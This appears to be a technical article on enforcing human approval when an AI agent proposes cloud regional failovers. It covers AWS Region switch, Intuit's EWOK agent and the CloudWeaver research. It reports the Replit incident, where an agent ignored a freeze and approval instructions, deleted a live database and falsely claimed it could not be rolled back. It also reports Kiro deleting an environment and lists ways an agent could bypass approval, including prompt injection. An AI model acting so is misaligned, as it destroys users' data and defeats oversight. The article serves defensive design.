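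The formula omits several costs. Breaching the RTO may bring contract penalties, which would make the 31st minute much more expensive than the 30th. A review can also increase data loss if region A is cut off but still taking payments. However, the formula also includes a cost for delay when the agent has raised a false alarm, even though waiting costs nothing while region A is working. At an error rate of 5%, this overstates the cost of delay by only a few per cent.

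The formula's use of an average for L matters more, because a company might survive ten losses of $1 million but not a single loss of $10 million. It could reasonably pay for a review that costs more than it saves on average, much as it pays for insurance.

The size of f depends partly on the recovery plan. AWS advises a company to re-examine its plan if managers decline to start a failover even though the RTO is at risk, because the managers may doubt that the plan will work. Testing the standby more often could therefore reduce the harm from refusals without changing the review.

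### GitHub's failover in 2018

GitHub's October 2018 outage gives some idea of how large L can be. Conventional software, not an AI agent, carried out the failover, and GitHub published a timeline of the long recovery.

| Time (UTC) | Since the fault | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:52 | 0 | The network link fails for 43 seconds; Orchestrator starts moving the primary databases to the West Coast |
| 22:54 | 2 minutes | Monitoring software raises alerts |
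| 23:02 | 10 minutes | Engineers establish that many database clusters are in an unexpected state |
| 23:13 | 21 minutes | GitHub calls in more database engineers |
| 23:19 | 27 minutes | Staff decide to pause some features to protect users' data |
| 00:41 | 1 hour 49 minutes | Restoration from backups is under way |
| 11:12 | 12 hours 20 minutes | All primary databases are back on the East Coast |
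| 16:24 | 17 hours 32 minutes | The remaining copies have caught up |
| 23:03 | 24 hours 11 minutes | GitHub clears its backlog and reports normal service |

The link came back before an approver could have opened a request to review this failover. This favours requiring a review, since the delay alone would probably have prevented the damage. But a rule that made the software wait one minute and check again would have had the same effect without waking anybody. The payments company can add such a wait to its detection stage to filter out faults that fix themselves, at a cost of $5,000 per outage.

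If the network fault had lasted longer, the wait would only have postponed the problem. GitHub's East Coast applications couldn't work with West Coast databases because each request took too long to cross the country and back. An approver who knew this could have refused the move, but one who didn't might well have approved it, since GitHub had never seen an internal network split on that scale.

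GitHub's engineers also found it hard to predict how long the repair would take, even though they had all the data. They tested restoring backups every day but had never had to rebuild an entire cluster from them. At about 06:51 they told users to expect recovery in two hours. They had assumed the copies would catch up at a steady pace, but the work slowed as users in Europe and the United States began their day, and it took more than nine hours. GitHub then had to work through more than five million queued notifications to other software, and dropped about 200,000 of them because they had expired.

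At $5,000 a minute, an outage of 24 hours and 11 minutes would cost the payments company more than $7 million. Parts of GitHub's service kept working, so a comparable day might cost less. The $1 million used for L above covers only 3 hours and 20 minutes of full outage, and is probably too low for a failover that leaves two diverging databases. A higher L would justify a longer review. GitHub's incident can't be used to estimate p, though, because companies rarely publish long accounts of automatic failovers that worked.

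### Starting a failover automatically or by hand

AWS advises having a person start an automated failover because a false alarm causes needless downtime and data loss, reasoning that resembles the formula. AWS's *REL13-BP05 Automate recovery* lists starting a recovery automatically as a mistake when the risk of downtime or data loss is high. It also lists relying on staff to click through a console, and giving them no way to stop a recovery that is going wrong. It recommends automatic correction for minor faults that pose little risk to data.

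The same guidance recommends building failover mechanisms for "hands-free recovery". This seems to conflict with the warning, but a company can follow both if it sorts its failovers by how much data each could lose. AWS's *Automating your DR strategy* offers a similar compromise for companies with a demanding RTO. It suggests using software to detect a regional failure and start the failover, with manual overrides as an option, but cautions that false alarms can cause unnecessary failovers.

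A service with an RTO of 30 seconds can't wait for an approver who takes four or five minutes to reach. For the strictest objectives, AWS accepts automatic failover if deep health checks combine several signals. Yearly or quarterly availability targets can also rule out a review. Google calculates that a service promising 99.99% availability can be down for about 13 minutes in a quarter. The payments company's failover takes 18 minutes even without a review, so a single failover would exceed that limit.

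*Humans aren't fast enough for 4 9's*, also from incident.io, argues that systems should survive the first 15 to 30 minutes unaided. This gives the person on call time to wake up and check what the system has done without having to make decisions under time pressure. The approach works well for actions that the company can still correct half an hour later, but badly for promoting a lagging database, because by then region B has taken half an hour of new payments. GitHub's engineers faced this problem when they began planning their repair.

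The case for automatic failover is much stronger when the standby holds every record. AWS's zones within a region have links fast enough for synchronous replication, in which the database stores each write in both places before confirming it. A mistaken move between zones then causes a short interruption but loses no data. If that lowers L to $100,000 and the other inputs stay the same, the longest worthwhile delay falls to about two seconds, which is too short for any human review. After its outage, GitHub likewise considered the automatic choice of a new primary database generally safe within a region.

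A company that needs to recover within seconds of losing a region must first reduce the possible data loss by paying for synchronous replication between regions, which slows payments. Otherwise, it must agree in advance to lose the last 20 seconds of payments and write down the conditions under which the orchestrator may fail over without human approval. Managers would then decide months before the outage, without knowing what would fail.

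## Making the orchestrator enforce the approval

The payments company has made time for an approver to review the promotion of region B's database, but it still has to make sure that the promotion can't happen without the approver's consent. The easiest method is to write "ask before you change anything in production" into the agent's prompt, the instructions a language model receives with its task. Agents usually follow such instructions, but when one doesn't, nothing outside the model stops the action. In two incidents in 2025, agents made destructive changes because they had direct access to live systems.

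### The Replit and Kiro incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application for its members with an AI coding agent from Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

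The agent could delete the records because its development work and the live application used the same database. Lemkin hadn't known this. When some of the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands, and nothing blocked them from reaching the live data. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. The same mistake in a regional outage could lead the payments company to give up records it could have saved.

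Replit responded by separating the two databases and restricting the agent to the development copy by default. Each published application now has its own production database. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan, though SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. The separate database is a stronger control because the agent can't delete records it can't reach, whatever its prompt contains.

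The facts of the AWS incident are in dispute. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention.

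Amazon blamed user error in configuring a role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related outage at AWS. Amazon called this entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

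Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites Amazon as saying that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder reported that the AI tools had the same level of permission as a human operator and that AWS did not yet require a second person to review the changes. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access.

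Amazon has not changed its explanation, but Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Outsiders can't settle how much blame belongs to Kiro and how much to the employee, but removing the role's permission to delete the environment would have prevented a mistake by either one from deleting it.

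### Closing the other routes to production

The payments company separates proposing an action from carrying it out, so only the executor has credentials for production. This blocks the most obvious way for an agent to bypass approval, but the agent may have several others.

- An agent on an engineer's laptop may be able to use the engineer's login. It should run under a separate identity that can only read production data.
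- An agent that can merge code can change production through the normal release process. A person has to review its code before release.
- An agent that can edit the workflow or the policy rules can remove the approval step. Those files need separate permissions.
- An agent that can post in the channel where the orchestrator looks for approvals can approve its own proposal. The orchestrator should accept a decision only from an approver who has logged in.
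- An agent may be able to call another tool or agent that has wider permissions. Each of those needs the same restrictions.

Engineers can test this by using the agent's identity to try to promote a test database directly. The cloud provider should refuse the command. If it succeeds, the agent can bypass the approval step, regardless of how firmly the prompt is worded.

### How Intuit's EWOK Agent runs a failover

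Intuit, the company behind TurboTax and QuickBooks, has described in detail a recovery agent built on this separation. Its Ecosystem Wide Orchestrator Kit, or EWOK, is a conventional system that moves services between AWS regions. The owners of each service write a file listing the stages of its recovery, and EWOK carries them out. EWOK Agent, added later, turns an engineer's plain-language request into an EWOK run. Intuit reports that its teams have used the agent for eight months.

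Intuit credits EWOK, which predates the agent, with cutting recovery times from several hours to about 20 minutes for the services it supports. Intuit (2025) also described a platform that automatically added capacity in a second region, promoted standby databases and redirected traffic. The agent addresses tasks that EWOK had left to experienced engineers, such as choosing the right workflow, confirming that a service is ready to move, and handling exceptions. Intuit doesn't report how much time the agent has saved.

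The system has four layers.

| Layer | Contents | Part in a failover |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Intuit's engineering portal and programming tools | The engineer types a request |
| Agent | A language model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, with content filters and a control loop | The model selects a skill and fills in its fields |
| Skill | Files that define what the model can request | The skill turns the model's choice into a structured request |
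| Execution | EWOK and its conventional code | EWOK checks the request and runs the workflow |

A skill is a file that lists the fields of a request, with the type of value each takes, and contains instructions for the model. The failover skill has fields for the operation, the service, the environment and, where needed, an incident number. The operation can be listing the available workflows, starting a failover or checking its status. There is no field for a database command, so the model can't ask EWOK to delete records the way the Replit agent deleted Lemkin's.

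Suppose that an engineer asks the agent to fail over the payments gateway in production. The request then goes through these steps.

1. The model selects the failover skill and fills in the service and environment.
2. The skill's executor checks each value against lists of known services and regions, and rejects anything else.
3. EWOK finds the service's recovery workflows. If several apply, the agent asks the engineer to choose.
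4. EWOK runs a readiness check to establish that it can safely move the service's traffic.
5. EWOK applies its policy gates, which are organisational rules such as a freeze on changes during tax season.
6. EWOK opens a change record, the formal entry that authorises and documents a production change. No production workflow runs without one.
7. EWOK starts the workflow and gives the run a unique execution ID. It reports on each stage and closes the change record at the end.

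Intuit's sample workflow adds capacity, promotes the database, switches the cache (a store of frequently used data) and then redirects traffic. It doesn't list fencing as a separate stage. If the payments company copied this design, it would have to add a fencing stage before the database promotion.

The model has no credentials and no network connection to EWOK. The executor obtains temporary permissions for each request and makes the calls. This limits the damage from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, an attacker could put an order to fail over a service into an alarm's description. Intuit filters such text but acknowledges that no filter catches everything, so the executor also checks the values.

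These checks can't show whether the failover is a good idea. A request that names a real service in a real region passes the check against the lists, even if an attacker supplied the names or the model picked the wrong service by mistake. Someone who knows what has failed still has to judge whether the failover makes sense.

Intuit also limits how often the agent can act. Requests for each service go into a queue that removes duplicates, and a service can't fail over again until a cooldown has passed. A separate control blocks rapid repeated requests. These limits stop a confused agent, or an unauthorised user, from repeatedly moving a service between regions. A cooldown could also delay a necessary return from a faulty region B, so the payments company would need to let an authorised person override it.

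The agent works in a loop. It calls the model, runs the skill the model selects, and returns the result to the model for the next decision. If the agent hasn't finished after a fixed number of rounds, the loop ends with an error. The loop also stops if a content filter blocks the request, so the model can't keep rephrasing the request until it gets through.

### Which of Intuit's controls depend on the model

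Code and prompts can each enforce part of a policy, as they do with the freeze rule. During a freeze, EWOK's code rejects a failover request unless it includes an incident number or an emergency justification of 24 to 100 characters. The skill's instructions then tell the model to ask the engineer for one of the two and resubmit the request once.

But the model passes the answer on. If it invented a 30-character justification instead of asking, the request would still have the right form. Intuit doesn't describe a check that the incident exists or that a person supplied the text. The payments company could close this gap by taking the answer from a form that the engineer fills in after logging in, and by looking up the incident number in its records.

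Intuit also requires explicit human approval for destructive or irreversible steps and for overriding a freeze. Its sample code for the loop runs whatever skill the model selects without pausing for approval. The code is only illustrative, and Intuit requires the same approvals for the agent as for a human operator, so EWOK may well enforce them, though Intuit does not confirm this in its published account.

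The table sorts the controls by whether they would still work if the model ignored its instructions.

| Control | Location | Works if the model ignores its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials for the model | Executor | Yes |
| Lists of known services and regions | Executor | Yes |
| Readiness check | EWOK | Yes |
| Rejection during a freeze | EWOK | Yes |
| Asking the engineer for a reason to override the freeze | Skill instructions | No |
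| Stopping after a failed step | Skill instructions | No, though the queue and cooldown limit repeats |
| Limit on rounds | Loop code | Yes |
| Change record | EWOK | Yes |
| Approval of irreversible steps | Not specified | Unclear |

A company can draw up the same table for its own system. Any control with "no" in the last column needs a backup control in code if its failure could cause data loss.

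Engineers at Intuit wrote the account with an architect from AWS, which sells the model service the agent uses. They don't report how many failovers the agent has run, how often it chose the wrong service or workflow, or how often an engineer stopped it. The account is good evidence that a large company can build such a system and use it in production, but not of how reliable the agent is.

### The approval as a state machine

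The payments company can build its approval step as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them only in ways its designers have listed. Each proposed action goes through up to seven states.

| State | What happens | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent submits a plan | Checked, cancelled |
| Checked | The orchestrator tests the plan's values, the standby's readiness and the policy rules | Awaiting decision, rejected, cancelled |
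| Awaiting decision | The orchestrator stores the request, notifies the approver and stops | Approved, rejected, expired, cancelled |
| Approved | The orchestrator records who approved which plan, and when | Rechecked, expired, cancelled |
| Rechecked | The orchestrator tests the conditions again | Executed, cancelled |
| Executed | The executor carries out the action | Verified, or an alert to engineers if the action fails |
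| Verified | Tests confirm that the action had the intended effect | None |

The states "rejected", "expired" and "cancelled" are final. If the agent or the approver wants to change the plan, the new version starts again as a proposal. For actions that the policy rules allow without approval, such as adding servers in region B, the orchestrator moves the action straight from "checked" to "rechecked".

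An action that needs approval can't go from "proposed" to "executed" without passing through "approved". The agent can send an urgent message or claim that an engineer has already agreed, but neither moves the action to "approved". A request that nobody answers can only expire or be cancelled.

Unlike rejection, cancellation doesn't require a judgment about the plan. An engineer might cancel the promotion because region A has recovered. Once the executor has sent the promotion command, cancelling can only prevent later steps.

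### Waiting for the decision

An approver may take ten minutes to respond, and the orchestrator's server could fail in that time. If the orchestrator keeps the request only in memory, a restart erases it. The approver might then approve a request that no longer exists while the agent submits another.

Software for durable workflows avoids this by saving the result of each step outside the program that runs it. After a crash, a new copy of the program reads the saved history and resumes from the last completed step. *Better together* (Herrera and Syed, 2026) describes this arrangement in Temporal, a commercial workflow system. In its demonstration, an AI agent assesses a loan application and sometimes refers it to a person. The workflow can wait minutes or days for the decision without keeping a server running, and it survives a crash during the review without losing the applicant's data.

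This comes from Temporal's own publicity, and a loan application is a much easier case than a regional outage. The payments company also has to keep the saved history where the failure of region A won't affect it. Durable waiting then preserves the request, but it doesn't ensure that the request still makes sense when the answer arrives.

### Tying an approval to one exact plan

Suppose the approver agrees to promote region B's database with an estimated loss of 20 seconds of payments. The agent then changes its plan to use a copy that is five minutes behind. If the orchestrator has recorded only "failover approved", it could apply the approval to the new plan.

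To prevent this, the orchestrator has to store the full plan with the request. For the payments company, the plan would include:

- the service, the old region and the new one
- the exact database copy to promote
- the version of the workflow and the order of its steps
- the largest acceptable loss of data
- the conditions that must hold when execution starts

The orchestrator then calculates a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It saves the code with the approval and calculates it again before execution. If the codes differ, the plan is not the one the approver saw, and the orchestrator does not run it.

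When an approver changes the plan, the new version needs a new check, because people make mistakes under pressure too. If the approver replaces the database copy, for example, the orchestrator tests the replacement and asks for confirmation of the revised plan.

The plan should state limits rather than figures that change constantly. If it states that the standby is exactly 20.3 seconds behind, the approval will be out of date almost immediately. The payments company can instead set a limit of 60 seconds to match its RPO. The approver accepts any loss up to that limit, and the orchestrator measures the actual delay just before promotion.

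AWS's DevOps Agent avoids this problem by requiring a separate approval for every change. In the payments company's version, one approval can cover several steps, but only those in the approved plan and in the approved order.

### When requests and approvals expire

The company needs two time limits, one for answering the request and one for using the approval. In its plan where preparation runs alongside the review, the orchestrator sends the request five minutes after the fault. Execution and verification take seven minutes after approval, so approval must come by minute 23 to meet the 30-minute RTO. The company could let the request expire then.

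The failover may still be worth doing after minute 23, because each further minute of outage costs $5,000. At expiry, the orchestrator should therefore collect fresh evidence and send a new request to more people. It should not carry out the old plan or silently abandon the failover.

An approval needs a time limit because conditions can change before the executor uses it. Suppose the approver agrees at minute 15 but the executor can't reach region B until minute 35. Region A may be working again by then. If approvals last five minutes, this one expires at minute 20, and someone has to look at the situation again.

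Approvals that expire too soon cause needless delays. If preparation takes 16 minutes instead of six, it finishes at minute 21, a minute after the approval expires. The approver then has to repeat the decision even though nothing has gone wrong. In that case, the company could make approvals last ten minutes or ask for the decision nearer the end of preparation.

### Checking again before execution

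A time limit can't detect a change that happens 30 seconds after approval, so the orchestrator repeats its checks immediately before the executor acts. For the promotion, it must confirm that region A is still failing, region B is healthy and has enough servers, the fencing has worked, and the possible data loss is within the approved limit.

Suppose region A is failing most payments but still accepting some, and the link between the regions breaks just as the orchestrator sends the request. The request shows a possible loss of 20 seconds of payments, but by the end of a ten-minute review the possible loss has grown to 620 seconds, more than ten times the RPO. The approver agreed to lose at most 60 seconds, so the recheck stops the promotion and the approver receives a new request with the current figure.

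The company should write these checks as conventional code and keep them short, because they run while the outage continues. If a check can't be completed, the orchestrator should treat its condition as unmet and alert a person, because proceeding would mean relying on information from before the approval.

### Preventing an action from running twice

An approver on a poor connection may tap "approve" twice, or two engineers may ask for the same failover. The orchestrator can handle both cases by making each approval valid for only one run. Intuit's queue removes duplicate requests before they start. Its requests also carry a timestamp and a number that the system accepts only once, so an attacker who records a valid request can't reuse it.

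A crash is harder to deal with. Suppose the executor sends the promotion command and the orchestrator crashes before recording the result. After the restart, the saved history shows an approved promotion but no outcome. The command may have worked, failed or never arrived. Running it again could cause harm, but assuming it worked could leave the payments service without a primary database.

Each action therefore needs an ID that stays the same when the orchestrator retries it. The executor records the IDs it has handled and returns the earlier result if it receives the same ID again. If it has no result, it queries the cloud provider to find out which database is now the primary before doing anything else.

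The command is also safer if it is idempotent, meaning that running it more than once has the same result as running it once. "Make region B the primary" is idempotent, but a second run of "switch to the other region" would send customers back to region A. Similarly, "bring the total to 30 servers" is safer than "add 20 servers", which would add 40 if it ran twice.

### Coordinating several agents and people

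The checks so far catch mistakes within a single recovery, but during a large outage, other agents and engineers may be changing the same systems. While the approver reads the request, an engineer could be removing idle servers from region B or repairing the network that the failover depends on. Even the final recheck can't catch a change made between the check and the command.

*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem. One agent wants to delete a virtual server permanently, while another wants to replace it by deleting and recreating it. If the replacing agent deletes the server first, the other agent's delete command fails, but that agent keeps retrying until it deletes the replacement as well. If the deleting agent goes first, the replacing agent finds the server missing and creates a new one. The outcome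 depends on timing, and the cloud provider's error messages don't show either agent that the other has a conflicting aim.

The researchers, from the University of Hong Kong, Microsoft and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, are building a system called CloudWeaver to prevent such conflicts. It sits between the cloud provider and the people and agents who send the provider commands. CloudWeaver keeps a global map of cloud resources and their connections, including dependencies. Each session, meaning one agent's or person's piece of work, gets a local view of only its own resources and those it shares.

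When a session sends a command, CloudWeaver first checks it against the local view and works out its effects on the global map. It then plans which resources the command needs, without holding up other sessions. Just before execution, it checks the plan against the current map, locks the resources and reserves any capacity needed. It sends the command to the provider only after these steps. If the command conflicts with another operation, CloudWeaver rejects, queues or retries it, depending on policy. It also sends the session a report identifying the resources in conflict and the aim of the blocking operation.

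The locks follow the cloud's hierarchy of regions, network sections and servers. To create a server, CloudWeaver locks the server exclusively and places a weaker lock on the network section and region that contain it. The weaker lock allows other servers to be created there but prevents anyone from deleting the network section.

Capacity needs a different method, because two operations can conflict without touching the same resource. Suppose region B's quota allows 50 more servers, and the payments service and another service each need 30. Each request is valid by itself, but together they exceed the quota. CloudWeaver reserves 30 for whichever request it admits first and stops the other before it reaches the provider. If the other service needed only 20, both could proceed. Intuit's *EWOK*, a summary of a conference talk, describes a service with a similar purpose, which uses available capacity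 to decide the order of up to 100 simultaneous failovers.

Li and colleagues tested CloudWeaver with six operations from three sessions on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two sessions each tried to add a section to the same network, while the third worked on a separate network. They compared CloudWeaver with running the operations one at a time and with running each operation as soon as its prerequisites were complete.

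| Method | Operations completed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6 of 6 | 33.03 seconds |
| Everything that is ready, at once | 5 of 6 | 18.33 seconds |
| CloudWeaver | 6 of 6 | 25.55 seconds |

The fastest method failed because Azure rejected one of two simultaneous changes to the same network. CloudWeaver made those changes one at a time while unrelated work continued, and took 22.6% less time than running everything in sequence.

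The test was small and included neither a failover nor a human approval, but it confirms that CloudWeaver could avoid one known conflict without queuing every operation. The researchers also checked the locking design with formal methods and proved that operations can't block one another forever. The proof doesn't establish that CloudWeaver's rules for each provider cover every conflict, and a missing rule would let a harmful pair of operations through.

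The payments company could use the same approach to close the gap after its recheck. The orchestrator can take the locks on region B after approval, repeat its checks, and hold the locks until it has verified the failover. It shouldn't take them when it sends the approval request, because other teams might then have to wait ten minutes to make urgent repairs. If another operation already holds a lock, the approver can see whose it is and decide whether to wait.

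CloudWeaver can block only the commands that pass through it. If an engineer changes region B another way, CloudWeaver detects the change only when it later updates its map from the provider. The payments company therefore has to send its engineers' routine changes through CloudWeaver along with the agent's proposals, at least for the resources that a failover needs.

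## Placing approval steps in a failover workflow

A failover workflow can stop for approval at several points, but the approver has little evidence to judge if it stops too early and can't prevent the damage if it stops too late. AWS sells a recovery orchestrator called Region switch that has a built-in approval step, and an example plan in its documentation includes two. Region switch is conventional software with no language model.

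Engineers write a Region switch plan in advance as a series of steps. Each step contains one or more "execution blocks", such as one that adds servers or one that waits for a person's approval. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Application Recovery Controller Region switch*, the plan runs from the region taking over, so it doesn't depend on the failed region.

### The steps in AWS's example plan

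AWS's *Tutorial* sets out a seven-step plan. The table labels the two regions A and B, as in the payments example, and adds what the company would have to do to reverse each step.

| Step | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scale | Region B adds servers until it matches region A | Remove the servers |
| 2. First approval | The plan waits for a person | Nothing to reverse |
| 3. Maintenance page | Region B publishes a maintenance page | Take the page down |
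| 4. Fencing | Region A stops accepting traffic | Reopen region A; the refused payments are gone |
| 5. Second approval | The plan waits for a person | Nothing to reverse |
| 6. Database switchover | Region B's database becomes the primary | Switch the database back |
| 7. Traffic redirection | Routing switches send customers to region B | Switch the database and the routing back |

The first approval comes just before fencing and protects whatever service region A still provides. Until then, the plan has only added servers, and customers have noticed nothing. Fencing turns all customers away from the region. If the agent has mistaken the failure of one zone for the loss of the region, an approver who declines keeps the other zones working.

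The second approval protects the records. After fencing, neither region takes payments, and region B's database has not accepted any, so the company can still reopen region A without merging two sets of records. The approver can also check whether the fencing worked and how far region B's copy is behind, which nobody could know for certain at the first approval. However, the service is down everywhere while the approver reads.

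Scaling comes before the first approval because it is slow and easy to reverse. It may also fail. AWS warns that its scaling blocks don't guarantee capacity, since region B may not have enough free machines when the plan runs. An approver who answers after scaling knows whether region B has enough servers and can refuse to fence region A if it doesn't.

However, the tutorial runs its steps in sequence, so the plan doesn't request approval until scaling has finished. In the payments example, this would delay the request from minute 5 to minute 11 and lengthen the outage from 22 minutes to 28. The company can avoid the delay by having its own alerting software contact the approver when the plan starts. The approver can then read the evidence while the servers start, and answer when the plan reaches the approval step.

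### How a person approves a step

Each approval block names a role that a person takes on after logging in. AWS's *Manual approval execution block sample policy* gives this role a single permission, to approve steps in one named plan. The approver's answer identifies the plan, the run and the step. According to AWS's *ApprovePlanExecutionStep*, the answer must be "approve" or "decline" and can include a comment of up to 1,024 characters.

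An approver who wants a different database copy therefore has to decline, and someone has to start a new run with a different plan. The approver's answer also has no field for the maximum acceptable data loss, so the payments company would have to enforce its 60-second limit separately, in a block that runs the company's own code after the approval.

Engineers can set a time limit of one minute or more for the approval. If it passes without an answer, the plan pauses and someone has to choose between three options:

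- Retry the step, which gives the approver another chance to answer.
- Skip the step, which lets the plan continue without the approval.
- Cancel the run. AWS describes no automatic undo, so the company should assume that any fencing stays in place until someone removes it.

The command for skipping a step, described in AWS's *UpdatePlanExecutionStep*, needs a different permission from the one for approving it. A person who can't approve the failover might still be able to skip the approval, so the payments company should give both permissions to the same people.

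Sample code needs similar care. Pulumi (2026), whose software lets engineers define cloud systems in code, publishes an example plan with a 60-minute limit on each approval, twice the payments company's RTO. The example also uses the same role to run and approve the plan, but the company needs separate roles for these.

### Planned and unplanned runs

The database step in the tutorial is a switchover, which works only if both regions are healthy. Aurora waits until region B's copy has caught up, makes region A's database read-only, and then promotes the copy, so the company loses no payments.

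In a failover, Aurora promotes the copy without waiting for any missing payments, which stay in region A. Aurora also tries to block writes in region A, but AWS calls this a best-effort attempt that may time out if several zones have failed. Once region A recovers, Aurora tries to save a snapshot of the old database, and staff may be able to recover the missing payments from it.

Region switch has a "graceful" mode for planned moves and an "ungraceful" mode for emergencies. According to AWS's *About Region switch*, the ungraceful mode runs only the necessary steps and changes or skips some blocks.

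| Block | Graceful mode | Ungraceful mode |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own code, such as the fencing function | Runs | Can be skipped, if engineers chose this |
| Stopping region A from processing queued events | Runs | The operator can override it |
| Aurora database | Follows the default, a switchover in the tutorial | Fails over with possible data loss, if engineers chose this; otherwise follows the default |

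The second row comes from AWS's *ARC Region switch adds Lambda event source mapping execution block* (2026). Stopping region A first helps prevent both regions from processing the same event, which in a payments service could charge a customer twice. In an emergency, region A may be too damaged to respond to the stop command.

A company that copied the tutorial exactly could find that its plan didn't work in a real disaster, because the tutorial doesn't choose an ungraceful option for the database. Without one, according to AWS's *Amazon Aurora Global Database execution block*, Region switch attempts the same switchover in both modes. If region A were down, region B's copy could never catch up. The payments company therefore has to select the failover option when it writes the plan.

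The tutorial also runs its fencing function in region A, which may be completely down. If the ungraceful mode skips that function, the company has only Aurora's own attempt to block writes. The company should add a function that runs in region B and cuts off region A.

An operator can also switch a plan from graceful to ungraceful while it is running, or change the mode of a single step. This helps if region A fails completely halfway through a switchover. But the change may lose 20 seconds of payments when the approver believed the switchover would lose nothing, so the payments company should require a new approval for it.

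AWS's *ExecutionApprovalConfiguration* lists no ungraceful setting for the approval block. The plan therefore probably waits for approval in both graceful and ungraceful modes, but the company should confirm this in a drill.

### When nobody answers

If no one answers an approval request, the workflow can wait, escalate the request to another approver, proceed without approval, or undo its earlier steps to return to a safe state.

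If nobody responds to an approval request, Region switch holds the workflow. Its approval block has settings only for the role and the time limit, so the customer's own alerting software has to handle any escalation. Other products offer more choices. The manual for One Identity's access-management software covers escalation, automatic approval and halting a request after a time limit.

Companies also need to check how a product treats a refusal. In workflow software from Elastic, a search and security company, a refusal counts as a successful step, so the workflow continues unless its author has added a condition that checks the answer. A request that nobody answers, however, fails after 24 hours by default.

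The best response depends on what the company loses by waiting and what it could lose by acting.

| Step | Response to silence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add servers in region B | Proceed | The policy rules allow it without approval |
| Fence region A | Hold and escalate | Region A may still be taking some payments |
| Promote region B's database | Escalate, or reopen region A if it has recovered | Neither region is taking payments |
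| Redirect customers | Proceed if test payments succeed | The approval for the promotion can cover this step |
| Fail back to region A | Hold | Region B is serving customers |
| Delete the old database | Hold | Waiting costs only storage |

Going ahead with the promotion without an answer would be dangerous unless managers had accepted the loss of payments in advance, because otherwise the company would lose them without anyone having agreed to it.

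Returning to a safe state is useful only if one exists. If region A recovers while the plan waits for the second approval, the orchestrator can run a separate workflow that removes the fencing and reopens region A. If region A is still down, reopening it achieves nothing, so the orchestrator has to keep looking for an approver.

### One approval or several

A single approval is faster than several, but the approver has to decide on the later steps before seeing the results of the earlier ones. AWS used one approval in a demonstration with a 30-minute recovery time objective. An alarm started the recovery plan after a test of the website failed. The plan added servers, then paused until monitoring had confirmed the outage and a person had approved the failover. It then switched the database and redirected traffic.

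The approval was a useful safeguard in the AWS demonstration, because one failed request within a minute was enough to set off the alarm. But the simulated fault targeted the web servers and their load balancer, not the database, and the plan used a switchover. As AWS describes it, the approver didn't have to accept any data loss.

Approving each step separately would take longer. Suppose the payments company's approver needs ten minutes for the first approval, including the time to reach a computer, and two minutes for each later one. With separate approvals for the maintenance page, fencing, promotion and redirection, the outage would last 28 minutes instead of 22.

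A second approval that adds two minutes to an outage costs $10,000. It pays for itself only if it catches another 20% of the agent's mistakes, given the error rate and loss assumed earlier. That seems unlikely if the approver mainly checks the fencing and the replication lag, because code can check both in seconds.

For an emergency failover, the payments company therefore places one approval before fencing. The approval covers fencing, promotion and redirection, and allows a loss of at most 60 seconds of payments. After fencing, a custom block checks that region A has stopped accepting writes and measures the lag. If either check fails, the block fails. AWS's *GetPlanExecution* lists a state for runs paused by a failed step, so the plan can stop there until a person has looked at the problem.

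AWS's second approval makes more sense if different people are responsible for the two decisions. An operations engineer might have the authority to close region A, while only the head of payments can accept the loss of customers' records.

### One approver or two

A company can let any one of several people approve an action, or require two of them to agree. Region switch accepts one answer for each approval block, from anyone who can take on the role. Systems Manager, another AWS product, lets engineers list the approvers and set a minimum number of approvals. In one example, AWS lists three users and a role, and requires three approvals.

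Requiring two people to approve makes delays more likely. If each person misses 20% of alerts, as before, the first alert fails to produce a decision 4% of the time when either can approve, but 36% of the time when both must.

The payments company should therefore alert two people about an emergency failover and accept the first answer. It can require two approvals to delete the old database, because a day's delay does little harm and a mistake is permanent. In Region switch, it could do this with two consecutive approval blocks that use different roles, as long as nobody has access to both roles.

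### Letting an agent start the plan

An agent can help with a Region switch plan without being able to approve it. In the simplest arrangement, the agent recommends a plan and an engineer starts it. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Region switch in ARC* includes a read-only policy that would let the agent inspect plans and follow their progress. Region switch checks each plan's permissions, resources and capacity every 30 minutes, so the agent could also warn the engineer about any problem the latest check found.

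To save time, the agent's proposal could start the plan automatically. The design below is based on AWS's permissions, not on a documented deployment.

1. The agent sends the executor the name of the service, the region to activate, and its reasons.
2. The executor checks the service and region against its lists and selects the plan and mode.
3. The executor starts the plan and puts the agent's reasons in the comment field.
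4. Region B adds servers, and the plan stops at the approval block.
5. A person approves or declines under a role that neither the agent nor the executor can use.

The design is possible because starting a plan and approving a step need different permissions, as AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon ARC Region switch* shows. The executor needs permission to start the plan and read its status, but should not have permission to approve or skip steps, change the mode of a running plan, or edit the plan.

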